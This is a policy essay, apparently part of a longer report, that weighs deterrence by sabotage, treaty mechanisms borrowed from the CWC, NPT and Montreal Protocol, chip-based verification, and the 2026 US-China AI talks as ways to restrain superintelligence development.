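Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to restrain each other with threats. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate. Governments would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

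This approach needs no signatures and little trust, and it applies to holdouts as much as to members. Data centres are also easy targets. Belfield expected the largest ones to use as much electricity by 2030 as a city of a million people, which is hard to hide. Force and the threat of it have had some success before. A threat of airstrikes got Syria to join the CWC, and bombing removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium.

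But Assad kept much of what foreigners couldn't find, and Iraq's secret enrichment work began in earnest only after Israel had bombed its reactor. Bombs can't destroy a published method or a copied set of weights. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would be an attack by one nuclear power on another, so the threat of a strike is least believable between the two countries that lead in AI.

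Deterrence also requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but developers improve AI models gradually. Without an agreed limit, a rival would have to decide which training run justified an attack. Sabotage may therefore work better as the last step in enforcing a treaty, which is where Scher and colleagues put it, than as a replacement for one.

### Whether the comparisons mislead

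Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments can't stop AI from spreading, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They would rather strengthen society's defences. Another objection is that AI has little in common with CFCs or plutonium.

AI is certainly worth much more money than CFCs were. In the late 1980s American companies sold a little over $500 million of CFCs a year. Belfield thought that by 2030 the data centre for a single leading model could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Armies also want AI. Scher and colleagues point out that governments banned blinding laser weapons before the weapons became a common threat, but armies gave up little by agreeing. No earlier ban shows that states will forgo something this valuable to both business and the military.

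Factories could also replace CFCs with other gases, which the same companies often made. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which would preserve much of what people use AI for today. But a government that wants the most capable system possible has no safe substitute, and AI companies, unlike DuPont, have no replacement product to sell.

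A weaker objection is that private companies develop AI. Private companies also made CFCs, and American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the CWC. A government can usually control a company on its own territory, as the United States showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Companies' political influence is a more serious problem. The MIRI team expects companies outside the agreement to lobby their governments against joining, because the companies would keep the profits from success, while the whole world would suffer if they lost control of what they built.

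Limits on chips are easier to verify than limits on research, because inspectors can count chips and watch how a data centre uses them. The draft would also restrict research, and would check this mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that is still a lot of people to track.

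The draft is also weaker than the CWC on challenge inspections. The CWC requires a three-quarters vote to stop one, while the draft requires the Council to approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own satellites and informants.

These are good reasons to expect gaps in any agreement, but stronger defences may not be enough either. Scher and colleagues argue that attackers will have the advantage for at least a while, because an AI system could find weaknesses in computer networks before anyone repaired them. If so, an imperfect agreement that slowed attackers would still help defenders.

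### Testing the borrowed mechanisms

Each mechanism worked, or didn't, for reasons that may not apply to AI.

| Mechanism | Precedent | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on imports from outsiders | Montreal Protocol | Customs officers could recognise a refrigerator, but not a circuit board cleaned with CFCs |
| Technology in exchange for inspections | NPT | Holdouts could often buy on easier terms than members until 1992 |
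| Ban on helping outsiders | CWC | 57 of 193 members had not fully prohibited the forbidden dealings |
| Payment for joining | Multilateral Fund | Substitutes were cheap, so small sums were enough |

Members could probably enforce an import ban against a foreign company that sold AI subscriptions, because they could block payments to it. They would also have a reason to keep the ban, since it would protect their own companies. Barrett thought this kind of self-interest made the Montreal Protocol's ban believable. A ban on goods made with AI is more like the one the Protocol's members gave up in 1993. No customs officer can tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a circuit board. Members could solve this by refusing everything from an uncertified country, but that would cost them much more, and the threat would be harder to believe.

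Neither ban would stop people from downloading a model that its developer gives away. The bans would also have little effect on a government that wants superintelligence for its army, because it doesn't need foreign customers. The CWC's trade restrictions had the same weakness and did nothing to disarm Syria.

Access to chips is a stronger incentive, because an outsider would struggle to find another supplier. Belfield's bargain could work better than the NPT's did for a country with no chip industry, but it would be much weaker with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

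The bargain also shares a flaw with Article IV of the NPT, which lets members legally come close to a weapon. A country needs time to turn a civilian nuclear programme into a bomb, but the chips that run permitted AI services can also train forbidden models. A member running 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, before a challenge inspection on 24 hours' notice could begin.

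Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous access to the chips. A state that expelled the inspectors could still move quickly, and they concede that leaving chips in place gives other governments less time to react. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI.

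At first, gaps in national laws would matter less for AI than for chemicals, because few countries have researchers who could help an outsider much. But one person can be enough, as with A. Q. Khan, whose designs came from the Dutch company where he had worked. The MIRI team would pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that rogue states would have to offer more to hire them. Western governments and Japan paid for similar work by Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, but the comparison is limited because those scientists were poor and leading AI researchers are very well paid.

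Paying countries to join should work for the many states that have no frontier AI project and would give up little. An offer of computing time might be enough. The coalition would have to be careful about paying for surrendered chips, since some CFC producers expanded their factories to claim more compensation for closing them. States with serious AI projects would ask for far more, and under Verdier's model the founders would refuse to pay some of them.

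### What the United States and China have agreed

Any plan that starts with both leading countries needs them to cooperate. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks and to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but had not agreed to limit AI development.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Keeping chips out probably made the talks easier, but it also removed the most valuable thing the United States could offer.

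Analysts expected little from the summit in Washington later that week. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Both assessments were about right. The summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

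The talks between Trump and Xi produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a promise to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). China's account of the talks mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

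In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could help prepare for inspections. But when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). They discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), which a treaty banning it would have to do.

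The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit what anyone develops. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

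None of these commitments deals with third countries, but the two governments can still agree about an outsider when their interests match. The White House says both leaders agreed in September that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. Coe and Vaynman credit this kind of cooperation for the NPT's success.

With AI, however, the United States and China each worry mainly about the other. The United States tightened its chip controls again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has been courting other countries with open-source AI. Nuclear exporters also competed for customers until India's 1974 nuclear test frightened them into meeting.

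Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The NPT opened for signature five years later. If AI diplomacy also took five years, and the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would by then take about 4 × 10²³, less than half the amount above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.
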